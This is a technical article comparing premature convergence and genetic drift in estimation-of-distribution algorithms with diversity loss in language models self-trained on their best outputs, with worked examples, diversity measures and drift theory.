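# Premature convergence in estimation-of-distribution algorithms as a model of diversity collapse in language models trained on their own best outputs

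## The two loops and what it means for them to lose diversity

An estimation-of-distribution algorithm (EDA) is a search method for problems where it is easy to score a proposed solution but hard to work out the best one directly. It uses a probability model to generate solutions at random and improves that model in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of solutions from the model, scores them, keeps the best, and adjusts the model to produce more like those. Best-of-n self-training works in much the same way. A language model writes n answers to each of many prompts, a checker or scoring model picks out the good ones, and the developers fine-tune the language model on them, often repeating the process several times.

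Both procedures narrow what the model produces, which is their purpose up to a point. Narrowing becomes a problem when variety runs out before the search has found the best solution within its reach, which researchers in evolutionary search call premature convergence. They have had about thirty years to study it in EDAs, and much of what they know is mathematical. Self-training of language models is far newer, so it would be useful to know how much of the older theory applies to it.

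### Distributions over solutions and over answers

Most EDA theory deals with solutions written as strings of bits. A probability distribution over five-bit strings is a list of 32 numbers that add up to 1, one for each possible string. No computer could hold the list for strings of a hundred bits, so EDAs store a compact model that implies the distribution, as Krejca and Witt (2018) explain in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*. The simplest such model has one number per position, the probability of a 1 there. If the third number is 0.6, each new string has a 60% chance of having a 1 in third place. This model needs only five numbers instead of 32, but it treats the positions as independent, so it cannot represent a pattern such as "both of these bits are 1 or neither is".

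A language model also defines a distribution over texts. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The sampling program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), so each prompt has its own distribution over answers. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the model can express the dependencies that the simplest EDA misses. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution during sampling. At the sharp extreme, greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time.

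Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. An optimiser changes the model's parameters in small steps to make each token of those texts more probable, given the tokens before it. This corresponds to a refit, the step in which an EDA changes its model to give the selected solutions high probability. Fine-tuning differs from a refit in that the language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so making one answer more probable also shifts the probabilities of answers to other questions.

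### One round of each loop

Hauschild and Pelikan (2011), in *A Survey of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, illustrate the EDA loop with OneMax, a toy problem in which a string's score is the number of 1s in it. The best five-bit string is therefore 11111. The first batch has six random strings, and the three best, called the elite, are 11011, 10111 and 01011. The refit sets each position's probability of being 1 to the share of 1s at that position in the elite, which gives two thirds, two thirds, one third, 1 and 1. Six new strings are then sampled from those probabilities, and in the survey's run several of them are already 11111.

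For a language model, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe a typical round in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning). They sample n answers to each prompt in a batch and score them with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They then fine-tune the current model on the top answer for each prompt and begin again with the improved model. On mathematics or programming tasks, a verifier, which is a program that checks the final answer or runs the code, can replace the reward model, and every answer that passes may be kept.

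| Step | EDA | Best-of-n self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Usually every string equally likely | A trained language model with strong preferences |
| Sample | λ solutions | n answers to each prompt |
| Score | Fitness function | Verifier or reward model |
| Keep | The μ best of the λ | The best answer per prompt, or all correct ones |
| Refit | Match the elite's frequencies, or move part of the way | Fine-tune on the kept answers |
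| Repeat | Sample from the new model | Sample from the new model, often on the same prompts |

An EDA normally starts with maximum variety and loses it as it runs, while a language model starts with whatever variety its earlier training left, which may be large for one prompt and tiny for another. In self-training, an answer also competes only with other answers to the same prompt. If a verifier rejects all n answers to a prompt, that prompt adds nothing to the refit.

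### Where the two methods came from

EDAs grew out of genetic algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and breed new ones by crossover (splicing two parents together) and mutation (random changes). *Population-Based Incremental Learning* (Baluja, 1994) replaced the population with a vector of probabilities, one per position, partly because genetic algorithms lose their diversity anyway. Late in a run, the population consists of near-copies, so crossover has little to combine and a list of frequencies describes the population well enough.

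A year later Baluja and Caruana (1995), in *Removing the Genetics from the Standard Genetic Algorithm*, tested this on Four Peaks, a problem built to reward crossover. It has two easy but inferior optima, and combining a piece of each leads to a better solution. On one of the harder settings, Baluja's method reached the better region in 15 of 25 runs, while the best of five tuned genetic algorithms did so in 5. Baluja and Caruana attributed this to the genetic algorithms' populations converging too early for crossover to help. So premature convergence was part of the argument for EDAs from the start, although EDAs turned out to have the same problem.

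Self-training on filtered outputs has a separate history. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning on each problem, kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated. They used greedy decoding, so the model made one attempt at each problem per round (plus a second, with the answer as a hint, if the first failed). They trace the method to Expert Iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a fast learner imitates a slower, stronger player.

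Several variants followed in 2023, including RAFT in April. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, published in August, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to a hundred solutions per problem and fine-tuned once on the correct ones, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, published the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation. They raised the minimum score for answers with each fine-tuning step and kept the original human translations in the training data. In December, Singh and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards and restarted from the base model for every refit.

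By 2025, reinforcement learning with verifiers had replaced these methods as the standard way to train reasoning models. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) revisited RAFT as a simple baseline for this kind of reinforcement learning. RAFT's simplicity is useful here because sampling, selection and refitting stay separate enough to compare with an EDA step by step.

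### Wanted and unwanted convergence

In the OneMax example, the fourth and fifth positions reach probability 1 after a single round, which is harmless because the best string, 11111, has 1s there. The third position could have converged to the wrong value. Only one of the six starting strings, 10111, had a 1 there. If that string had been 10011, it would still have made the elite, but no elite string would have had a 1 in the third position. The refit would then have set the probability of a 1 there to 0, every later string would have had a 0 in that position, and the algorithm could never have produced 11111.

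This state, in which sampling produces only one value of a feature, is called fixation. Krejca and Witt note that in many EDAs a frequency that reaches 0 or 1 no longer changes, unless the designer keeps it away from those limits. Fixation is a success if the value is right, but if the value is wrong and the search has not yet found anything better, it is premature convergence. A program cannot distinguish the two from the model's spread alone.

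Self-training is meant to converge by eliminating wrong answers, but it can also converge in two unwanted ways. The model may still solve a problem but in fewer ways, or it may settle on one mediocre answer because the early rounds produced nothing better. The second danger mainly concerns graded rewards, which rank answers on a scale, since a verifier that can only pass or fail an answer cannot mark it as mediocre.

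The training objective doesn't make this distinction. Under Dong and colleagues' basic objective, the ideal model gives probability 1 to the highest-reward answer for each prompt and 0 to everything else. By that standard, losing all variety is the best outcome, provided that the reward is right and the search has found the best answer. Arguments for variety must rest on doubts about those two conditions, or on uses for the model that the reward leaves out.

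One model can produce more correct solutions than another but fewer distinct kinds. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training question from models of several sizes and counted solutions as distinct if they used different lists of equations. Their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question, of 5.25 distinct kinds. The largest, with 33 billion, averaged 88.7 correct solutions of only 2.78 kinds. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 brought the large model to 82.4 correct solutions of 4.77 kinds. Yuan and colleagues attributed the large model's lack of variety to overfitting on the training questions. These results compare models of different sizes, not successive rounds of one model, so they don't show that a loop destroys variety.

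They also found that the number of distinct solutions in the fine-tuning set predicted the benefit of fine-tuning better than the total number of solutions did. Variety among correct answers was therefore somewhat useful, at least on school mathematics. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), which studies models that learn from their own majority votes, calls the loss of this variety "selection-induced diversity collapse".

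### Four measures of diversity

Suppose a model gives ten answers to one word problem. Four are right, two by algebra and two by trial and error. Six are wrong, three by each method. Each answer has two binary features, its method and its correctness, which correspond to positions in a bit string.

**Variance per position** is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of samples with a 1 (or a "yes") at that position. It is 0.25 for method, the highest possible value, and $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ for correctness. It is 0 at fixation.

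**Heterozygosity** is the probability that two independent samples differ:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of kind $i$. The four kinds here have shares 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so $H = 0.74$. The measure comes from population genetics, where it gives the chance that two randomly drawn gene copies differ, as in *Population genetics of identity by descent* (2014). For a single yes-or-no feature it is exactly twice the variance.

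**Entropy** measures how unpredictable a sample is:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of the ten answers is 1.97 bits, just under the 2 bits for four equally common kinds. Rare kinds count for more in entropy than in heterozygosity, which squares each kind's share, making small shares nearly zero.

**Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Since it measures success, it reflects diversity only indirectly. The usual estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With n sampled answers to a problem, c of them correct, it is

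$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten answers, 15 contain two wrong answers, so the estimated pass@2 is $1 - 15/45 = 0.67$. The more obvious calculation, $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, is too low on average. The estimate assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

Here are the four measures for the starting model and for three states in which training might leave it:

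| | Start | Right, both methods | Right, algebra only | Wrong, algebra only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, method | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance, correctness | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heterozygosity | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass@1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pass@2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Heterozygosity drops from 0.74 to 0.50 even when the model loses only its wrong answers. Computed over the right answers alone, it starts at 0.50, stays there if both methods survive, and falls to 0 if only algebra does. Pass@k can miss the loss of a method, because on this one problem it is perfect whether or not trial and error has survived.

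The loss of diversity shows up only when pass@k is averaged over a set of problems. For example, one problem might be solvable only by algebra and another only by trial and error. A model that picks its method by a coin toss on each attempt solves each problem half the time, so its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@2 is 0.75. A model that always uses algebra solves the first problem every time and the second never, so its pass@k is 0.5 however many samples it draws.

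Variance per position can also miss a loss of diversity, as an example from Baluja and Caruana shows. One small population consists of the strings 0011 and 1100 in equal numbers, and another of 1010 and 0101. In both, half the strings have a 1 at any given position, so the variance at every position is at its maximum, as it would be if all sixteen four-bit strings were equally common. Yet each population contains only two distinct strings, and its heterozygosity is 0.50, compared with 0.94 for the full sixteen. A language model can represent such dependencies between features, so it could lose most combinations of features while each feature on its own still looked varied.

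All of these numbers except pass@k also depend on what counts as a kind. Yuan and colleagues treated 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different equations. Under a stricter definition, they would be one method, and the same answers would count as less diverse.

### Which predictions carry over

A model trained to imitate its own output loses variety by chance, even without selection. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) both analyse this process with the mathematics of genetic drift. Best-of-n self-training adds a judge that selects which outputs the model trains on. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats a loop whose successors must pass an independent test as a different process from self-imitation. EDA theory may help because it covers the effects of both finite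 sampling and selection.

The question is which predictions of EDA theory carry over to self-training, and under which conditions. The theory predicts, for instance, that a feature with no effect on the score will still drift to fixation if the elite is small, and that a plain refit cannot bring back a value once it has gone. The second prediction needs qualifying for language models, because they normally give every token some probability above zero. An answer is "gone" in their case when it is too rare to appear among n samples. Whether it stays gone depends on how fine-tuning on other prompts changes its probability, whether the next round starts again from the base model, and what else the developers put into the training data.

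## How an estimation-of-distribution algorithm fits a model to its elite

The OneMax example above used the simplest EDA, the univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA), which Mühlenbein and Paaß introduced in 1996. For strings of L bits, its model is a list of L probabilities, all of which start at 1/2. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample λ strings, making bit i a 1 with probability $p_i$, independently of the other bits.
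2. Score the strings and keep the best μ, breaking ties at random.
3. Replace each $p_i$ with the share of 1s at position i among those μ strings.

The old probabilities affect the new ones only through the strings they produced.

### One generation by hand

Take OneMax on four bits, with λ = 8 and μ = 4. Suppose the first batch is 1011, 0100, 1010, 0001, 1101, 0000, 0110 and 1000. The scores are 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 1, so four strings make the elite:

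| Elite string | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New probability of a 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The best string, 1111, was not in the batch, but the new model produces it with probability 9/64, up from 1/16. The chance that the next eight strings include it rises from 40% to 70%.

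A 1 adds the same amount to fitness in every position, yet only the first and third probabilities rose. If the algorithm had drawn unlimited samples and kept the best half, all four would have risen to 0.69. The actual values differ from 0.69 through sampling error, which is large here because four elite strings can only give frequencies of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1.

### Why this refit is maximum likelihood

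The likelihood of a model is the probability that it would generate the data in hand, which here means the elite. Branke, Lode and Shapiro (2007), in *Addressing Sampling Errors and Diversity Loss in UMDA*, note that UMDA's choice of probabilities maximises it. To see why, let $k_i$ be the number of elite strings with a 1 at position i. Since the model treats positions as independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per position:

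$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i^{k_i}(1-p_i)^{\mu-k_i}.$$

Each factor can be maximised separately. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{k_i}{p_i} - \frac{\mu-k_i}{1-p_i} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p_i = \frac{k_i}{\mu}.$$

For the first position in the example, the factor is $p^3(1-p)$. It equals 0.063 at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.105 at p = 0.75 and falls to 0.073 at p = 0.9.

If every elite string has a 1 at some position, that position's factor in the likelihood becomes $p^\mu$, which is largest at $p = 1$. Maximum likelihood therefore gives zero probability to any value missing from the elite, which is how UMDA reaches fixation.

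Fine-tuning a language model on its selected answers pursues the same objective, but in small steps, whereas UMDA jumps straight to the optimum.

### Moving only part of the way

Baluja's population-based incremental learning (PBIL) keeps some of the old model. If $f_i$ is the elite frequency at position i, the update in its modern form is

$$p_i' = (1-\rho)\,p_i + \rho f_i.$$

UMDA is the case ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the hand-worked generation would have moved the four probabilities only to 0.525, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.5. The elite from s rounds ago has weight $\rho(1-\rho)^s$, so at ρ = 0.1 an elite from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the newest. When ρ < 1, a single unlucky elite cannot bring a probability down to 0, because the update leaves at least $(1-\rho)p_i$.

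In experiments from 1994, Baluja drew 100 samples per round, moved the probabilities towards the best sample at a rate of 0.1, and occasionally nudged them at random to keep them from settling too quickly at 0 or 1. A year later, Baluja and Caruana drew 200 samples and moved the probabilities towards the best two in turn, at a rate of 0.005 each, which amounts to a ρ of just under 0.01.

The cross-entropy method is nearly the same algorithm, but Reuven Rubinstein developed it to estimate the probabilities of rare events, such as failures in a reliable network. Each refit selects the model with the lowest cross-entropy relative to the elite, that is, the lowest average of $-\log p(x)$ over the elite strings. This is the maximum-likelihood fit. In the basic version for discrete problems, the new model is a blend of this fit and the old model. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic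 Drift in EDAs*, point out that this update rule is the same as PBIL's, except that ρ may change from round to round.

### Learning from bad samples

The standard PBIL formula uses only the elite, but in the original report Baluja also tested a version that learned from the worst sample. It moved towards the best string and also moved away from the worst one, at rates between 0.025 and 0.1, but only at the positions where the two differed. Without this restriction, moving away from the worst string late in a run would also mean moving away from most of the best one, because the two are nearly identical by then. Baluja and Caruana summarise a comparison on 26 problems in which learning from the worst sample improved the results on 25.

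The compact genetic algorithm always uses a loser. It samples two strings per round, compares their scores, and changes the model only at positions where they differ:

$$p_i' = p_i + \frac{1}{K}\left(x_i^{\text{better}} - x_i^{\text{worse}}\right).$$

Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg (2008), in *iBOA*, explain the step size by imagining a population of K strings in which the winner replaces the loser. The share of 1s then changes by exactly 1/K at each position where the two strings differ. The algorithm stores only the probabilities, so it needs very little memory, and researchers have run it on a noisy problem with over a billion bits.

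Suppose 1011 beats 0110 on OneMax, with K = 10 and all probabilities at 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The second moved the wrong way because the winner had a 0 there and won because of its other bits. UMDA and PBIL can make the same error, since they also select whole strings and credit every bit in them. Best-of-n self-training can make it too when it fine-tunes on every token of a winning answer.

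### Models that capture dependencies

All the algorithms so far treat bits as independent. *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima* (Doerr and Krejca, 2023) introduces a test problem that shows the drawback of this assumption. The problem divides the string into pairs and gives a point for each pair whose bits match. On four bits, the optima are 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111.

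If the elite contains each of these once, every position has a 1 in half of the strings. UMDA then sets every probability back to 1/2, where it was before the search began, and only a quarter of its new strings will be optimal. On a hundred bits, the share would be one in $2^{50}$. An independent-bit model can produce a larger share of optima only by making its strings less varied. Doerr and Krejca prove that if such a model finds optima with more than a negligible probability, nearly all its samples differ from a single string in a number of positions that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

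Mutual-information-maximizing input clustering (MIMIC), which De Bonet, Isbell and Viola introduced in *MIMIC* (1996), avoids this choice by linking the positions in a chain. Each position's probability depends on the value at the position before it in the chain, which need not be its neighbour in the string. The algorithm starts the chain with the position that has the lowest entropy in the elite, then repeatedly adds the position that is most predictable from the last one added. Each conditional probability is again an elite frequency, the share of 1s at a position among the elite strings that have a given value at the preceding position in the chain.

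For the four optima above, all positions have the same entropy, so the chain can start at the first. The second bit always equals the first, so it comes next. The third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the second is, and the fourth always equals the third. This model generates only the four optima, each with probability 1/4. In Doerr and Krejca's experiments on longer strings, MIMIC sampled between about 10,000 and 45,000 optima per run for almost all string lengths, without producing any of them twice.

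De Bonet and colleagues had found a similar advantage on Six Peaks, a version of the Four Peaks problem with extra optima in which the 0s and 1s trade places. The best solutions there depend on which positions agree with each other. Winning strings that contradicted each other moved PBIL's probabilities back and forth. MIMIC needed about one fiftieth as many evaluations as the other methods tested.

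A chain still lets each position depend on only one other. Consider an elite of 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two bits look independent, but together they determine the third. The Bayesian optimization algorithm (BOA) can represent this pattern because its model is a Bayesian network, in which a position can depend on several others, called its parents. Pelikan and colleagues describe the standard way to build the network, which is to start with no links and repeatedly add the one that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The algorithm then sets the probabilities to the conditional frequencies in the elite.

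This search can miss a pattern that the model is able to represent. In the three-bit example, no single link improves the fit, so the search would stop before adding any. Richer models also leave fewer examples for estimating each probability. A binary position with four parents needs 16 probabilities, and an elite of 64 strings provides an average of only four examples for each.

*Evolutionary Computation* (2025) notes that an EDA can in principle use any kind of generative model. A language model resembles a Bayesian network in which each token's parents are all the earlier tokens, and a neural network replaces the frequency tables. Doerr and Krejca proved that a model with independent bits must choose between good samples and varied samples, but their result does not apply to a language model, because each token depends on the earlier ones. If self-training makes a language model lose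 all but one kind of correct answer, the cause must be the selection, the finite samples or the training procedure.

### Gaussian models for continuous problems

When solutions are lists of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part, the usual model is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The estimation of multivariate normal algorithm (EMNA) fits it by maximum likelihood. With elite points $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(\mu)}$, the new mean and covariance are

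$$m = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{\mu} x^{(k)}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{\mu}\left(x^{(k)}-m\right)\left(x^{(k)}-m\right)^{T}.$$

The covariance describes how far the elite spreads in each direction and which variables vary together. If a part works well only when its width is about twice its height, the fitted Gaussian stretches along the line of that ratio, and new parts sampled from it fall near the line. A model that treats bits as independent could encode the width and height but not the relation between them.

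A Gaussian has only one peak, however. If half the elite lies near −2 and half near 2, the fitted mean is 0, and the model is most likely to sample the gap between the two groups. A Gaussian is also symmetric, which *SN-EDA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a weakness when the search must move along a slope. Most of the elite then lies near the cut-off, with a long tail towards better values, but the fitted Gaussian extends equally far in both directions. The paper's algorithm keeps EMNA's mean and covariance but samples from a distribution with a longer tail in the direction of travel.

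Fixation is different in a Gaussian model, because a Gaussian with some spread in every direction gives every region a positive probability. The spread can still shrink until distant points are, in practice, never sampled. It can also fall to zero in some directions in a single update. For example, if the elite in a two-dimensional problem has only two points, every later sample will fall on the line through them.

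### Shapiro's class of simple EDAs

With so many models in use, a theory of diversity loss might seem to need a separate analysis for each. Shapiro, in *Diversity Loss in General Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2006), showed that two assumptions are enough for some general results on discrete problems:

1. The algorithm builds each new model using only samples from the previous model.
2. It sets the new model's probabilities by maximum likelihood.

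Shapiro called the algorithms that satisfy both conditions SML-EDAs, for "simple, maximum-likelihood". The class allows any method of choosing which positions depend on which, so it includes the simplest forms of UMDA, MIMIC and BOA.

Together, the two assumptions make fixation permanent, because maximum likelihood gives zero probability to any value missing from the elite, and without older data nothing can reintroduce it. Relaxing either assumption allows a lost value to return.

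PBIL with ρ below 1 falls outside the class because it mixes the elite frequencies with the old probabilities, which breaks the second assumption. The same goes for the cross-entropy method when it blends in the old model, and for the compact genetic algorithm, whose fixed steps do not fit the model to an elite at all. Another departure is the Laplace correction that Branke and colleagues tested, which replaces $k_i/\mu$ with

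$$\frac{k_i+\alpha}{\mu+2\alpha}.$$

With μ = 4 and α = 0.2, a bit that is 1 in all four elite strings is sampled as 1 with probability 0.95, so a 0 can still appear. Many implementations keep every probability between 1/L and 1 − 1/L, to similar effect. Doerr and Krejca's version of MIMIC does this, so strictly speaking it is not an SML-EDA either.

Other algorithms break the first assumption by reusing old data. The simplest case is elitism, which carries the best strings over from one round to the next. One EDA that Pelikan and colleagues review keeps running counts of pairs of bit values and multiplies them by 0.99 at each update, so the influence of earlier elites fades gradually. BOA satisfies the assumption in the version that *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* describes, where new strings replace the whole population. But the hierarchical version in *Parameter-less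 hierarchical BOA* breaks it by merging new strings into the old population to preserve useful diversity.

An algorithm outside the class can still lose its variety. Doerr and Zheng prove that PBIL eventually produces only one value of a neutral feature (one with no effect on the score) unless its designer keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. A smaller ρ delays this loss.

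## Diversity loss from finite samples

Sampling error kept two of the four probabilities from rising in the UMDA generation worked by hand. Its long-run effect is easiest to calculate for a neutral bit, because only sampling error changes that bit's probability.

### The variance of one neutral bit

Suppose the model makes a neutral bit a 1 with probability p. Selection takes no account of the bit, so at this position the elite is just μ random draws, however large λ was. The share of 1s among them, f, equals p on average and has variance $p(1-p)/\mu$. Under the PBIL update (with ρ = 1 for UMDA), the new probability $p'$ has an average of $(1-\rho)p + \rho p = p$, so the expected frequency never changes. But $p'$ is noisy. Doerr and Zheng calculate its variance as $\rho^2 p(1-p)/\mu$, and the bit's own expected variance falls by exactly that amount:

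$$E[p'(1-p')] = E[p'] - E[p'^2] = p - p^2 - \frac{\rho^2}{\mu}\,p(1-p) = \left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{\mu}\right)p(1-p).$$

For example, if a UMDA has an elite of four strings and p = 1/2, the new frequency is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The mean frequency is still 1/2. The variance $p(1-p)$ is 0 at frequencies 0 and 1, 3/16 at 1/4 and 3/4, and 1/4 at 1/2, so its average is 3/16. This is 25% below the original variance of 1/4, which matches the formula for μ = 4.

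With μ = 10, UMDA loses 10% of the expected variance per round and half of it in about 7 rounds. PBIL with the same elite size and ρ = 0.1 loses only 0.1% per round and takes about 690 rounds to lose half. Reducing ρ tenfold slows drift a hundredfold but slows the algorithm's response to real differences in score only tenfold, so it is often worthwhile.

Shapiro's *Scaling of Probability-Based Optimization Algorithms* gave an early account of diversity loss in PBIL on a flat landscape, where every string has the same score and so every bit is neutral. The probabilities stay at 1/2 on average, but each run moves toward some arbitrary string. Once a bit's probability reaches 0 or 1, the bit is fixed. Close to those limits, the samples nearly always agree, so the probability tends to stay there.

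Since the average cannot change, the probability that a bit ends at 1 equals its starting probability. A bit that starts at 1/2 ends at 1 in half of all runs, and one that starts at 0.9 does so in nine runs out of ten, so drift usually eliminates the value that was rarer at the start. The same equation applies to a language model trained on its own unfiltered text.

For a feature with more than two values, expected heterozygosity shrinks by the same factor, $1-\rho^2/\mu$, but the number of surviving values can fall much faster. With ten equally common values and a UMDA elite of ten, each value has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of being absent from the elite. Three or four values will therefore typically vanish in the first round, while expected heterozygosity falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

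The compact genetic algorithm changes each value's frequency less often at the start when there are many possible values, because its two samples seldom include any particular one. *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax* (2026) finds that with r values, a value's frequency changes in at most about one of every r steps just after initialisation. Accounting for this, which an earlier analysis had not done, improved the bound on the running time by a factor of about r.

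### How long a neutral bit lasts

Doerr and Zheng proved how long a neutral bit lasts in each of the simple algorithms. Their results give the order of magnitude, leaving out constant factors:

| Algorithm | Variance kept per round | Rounds until only one value appears | Rounds to lose half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMDA | $1-1/\mu$ | order μ | 7 (μ = 10) |
| PBIL | $1-\rho^2/\mu$ | order $\mu/\rho^2$ | about 690 (μ = 10, ρ = 0.1) |
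| Compact genetic algorithm | $1-2/K^2$ | order $K^2$ | 34 (K = 10) |

The PBIL result needs some explanation, because with ρ below 1 its probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of a 1 has fallen to a small value p. If no 1 appears in the next elite, the probability shrinks to $(1-\rho)p$, and it keeps shrinking by that factor for as long as 1s stay away. The chance that a 1 ever enters the elite again is therefore at most

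$$\mu p + \mu p(1-\rho) + \mu p(1-\rho)^2 + \dots = \frac{\mu p}{\rho}.$$

With μ = 10, ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.005, this is 0.5. So at least half of the runs that get this far never select another 1, even though a 1 has positive probability in every round. Doerr and Zheng say such a frequency "runs away".

They also bound the risk of early drift, which helps users choose a population size. For example, if the compact genetic algorithm runs for 10,000 evaluations on 100-bit strings, their formula gives a population size K of about 1,100 for at least a 90% chance that the frequency of every neutral bit stays between 1/4 and 3/4 throughout. Zheng and Doerr (2022) point out in *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* that, in general, the number of evaluations before drift becomes serious grows with the square of the population size.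 Doubling the population therefore allows about four times as many evaluations.

### Why a richer model does not prevent drift

All the algorithms in the table treat bits as independent, but Shapiro's 2006 theorem also covers models that represent dependencies. It shows that on a flat landscape, the total variance over all positions is multiplied by an expected factor of $1-1/\mu$ per round in every simple maximum-likelihood EDA. In his early paper on PBIL, Shapiro had thought that drift might matter less in more complex models.

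A maximum-likelihood fit reproduces the share of each value at each position in the elite. On a flat fitness landscape, the next elite is μ random draws from that model, and a sample of μ has on average $1-1/\mu$ times the variance of its source. A richer model can copy the elite more faithfully, but the elite has already lost some of the variety.

The first step of this argument holds exactly for independent bits, chains and trees, and for models in which each position depends on all the earlier ones, as in a language model. It can fail for some Bayesian networks, such as those in which a position has two parents with no link between them. If the parents happen to be correlated in the elite, the fitted model still treats them as independent, so it can give the wrong frequency for the child. The factor is therefore better treated as an approximation for BOA.

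Branke and colleagues simulated UMDA on a flat landscape with λ = 20, μ = 10 and strings of 100 bits, averaging over 50 runs. The algorithm had essentially converged to a single string after about 40 generations. This is consistent with the formula, by which the average variance per position should have fallen from 0.25 to $0.25 \times 0.9^{40} \approx 0.0037$. A bit that still varies among ten elite strings has a variance of at least $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so on average at most about four of the 100 bits could still have been varying.

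The 10% loss of variance per round has two sources. Drawing 20 strings from the model removes 5% of the variance, and keeping ten of them at random removes slightly more than 5% of what remains.

Shapiro notes that total variance, like variance per position, can fail to reflect a loss of diversity. For example, a chain model that produces only the strings 0101… and 1010… still has the maximum variance.

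The theorem has its harshest consequence for the needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one string has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Until the algorithm happens to sample the needle, it is searching a flat landscape and losing variety at the rate just given. Nearly every position becomes fixed within a number of rounds of order μL, where L is the string length. With λ proportional to μ, the algorithm samples on the order of $\mu^2 L$ strings in that time. There are $2^L$ possible strings, so it will almost certainly miss the needle unless μ grows at least as fast as

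$$\sqrt{2^L/L}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 230 for 20 bits, 166,000 for 40 bits and $10^{14}$ for 100 bits. The needle problem is hard for every method, and only methods that keep track of what they have already tried can do better than random guessing. Random guessing eventually finds the needle, but an EDA with too small a population almost never does, however long it runs.

### Bits that matter only later

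Most useful problems are not flat, but many have features that don't affect the score until the search has got other features right. LeadingOnes is the standard example. A string's score is the number of 1s before its first 0, so 11010111 scores 2, and the five bits after the first 0 have no effect. In a 100-bit string, bit 50 affects the score only if the first 49 bits are all 1, which at the start of a run happens on average once in $2^{49}$ samples.

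UMDA solves the problem from left to right. Each position is neutral and drifts until most of the selected strings have 1s in all the positions before it. It then begins to affect which strings are selected. *A Simplified Run Time Analysis of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm* (Doerr and Krejca, 2020) shows that the algorithm settles a roughly constant number of new positions per round if the ratio of λ to μ is fixed, so the last bits remain neutral for a number of rounds proportional to L. Drift fixes a neutral bit after about μ rounds, so if μ is much smaller than L, the last bits can become fixed at the wrong value before selection acts on them.

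Doerr and Krejca prove that with an elite of at least $64L\ln L$ strings, every bit's frequency stays between 1/4 and 3/4 with high probability until that bit starts to affect selection. For 100 bits, this means about 29,000 strings, which is a cautious estimate rather than a practical recommendation.

Branke and colleagues ran tests on LeadingOnes with 100 bits and an elite of ten. The standard refit stalled at a score of about 10, even with a sampling method that removed part of the loss. This is unsurprising given the formula, because after a few dozen rounds drift has fixed most of the later bits, about half of them at 0. The search can't get past the first of these wrong bits, and the chance that ten such bits in a row all drift to 1 is about one in a thousand. Methods that kept a minimum of diversity reached about 80, which supports the view that fixation stopped the standard version.

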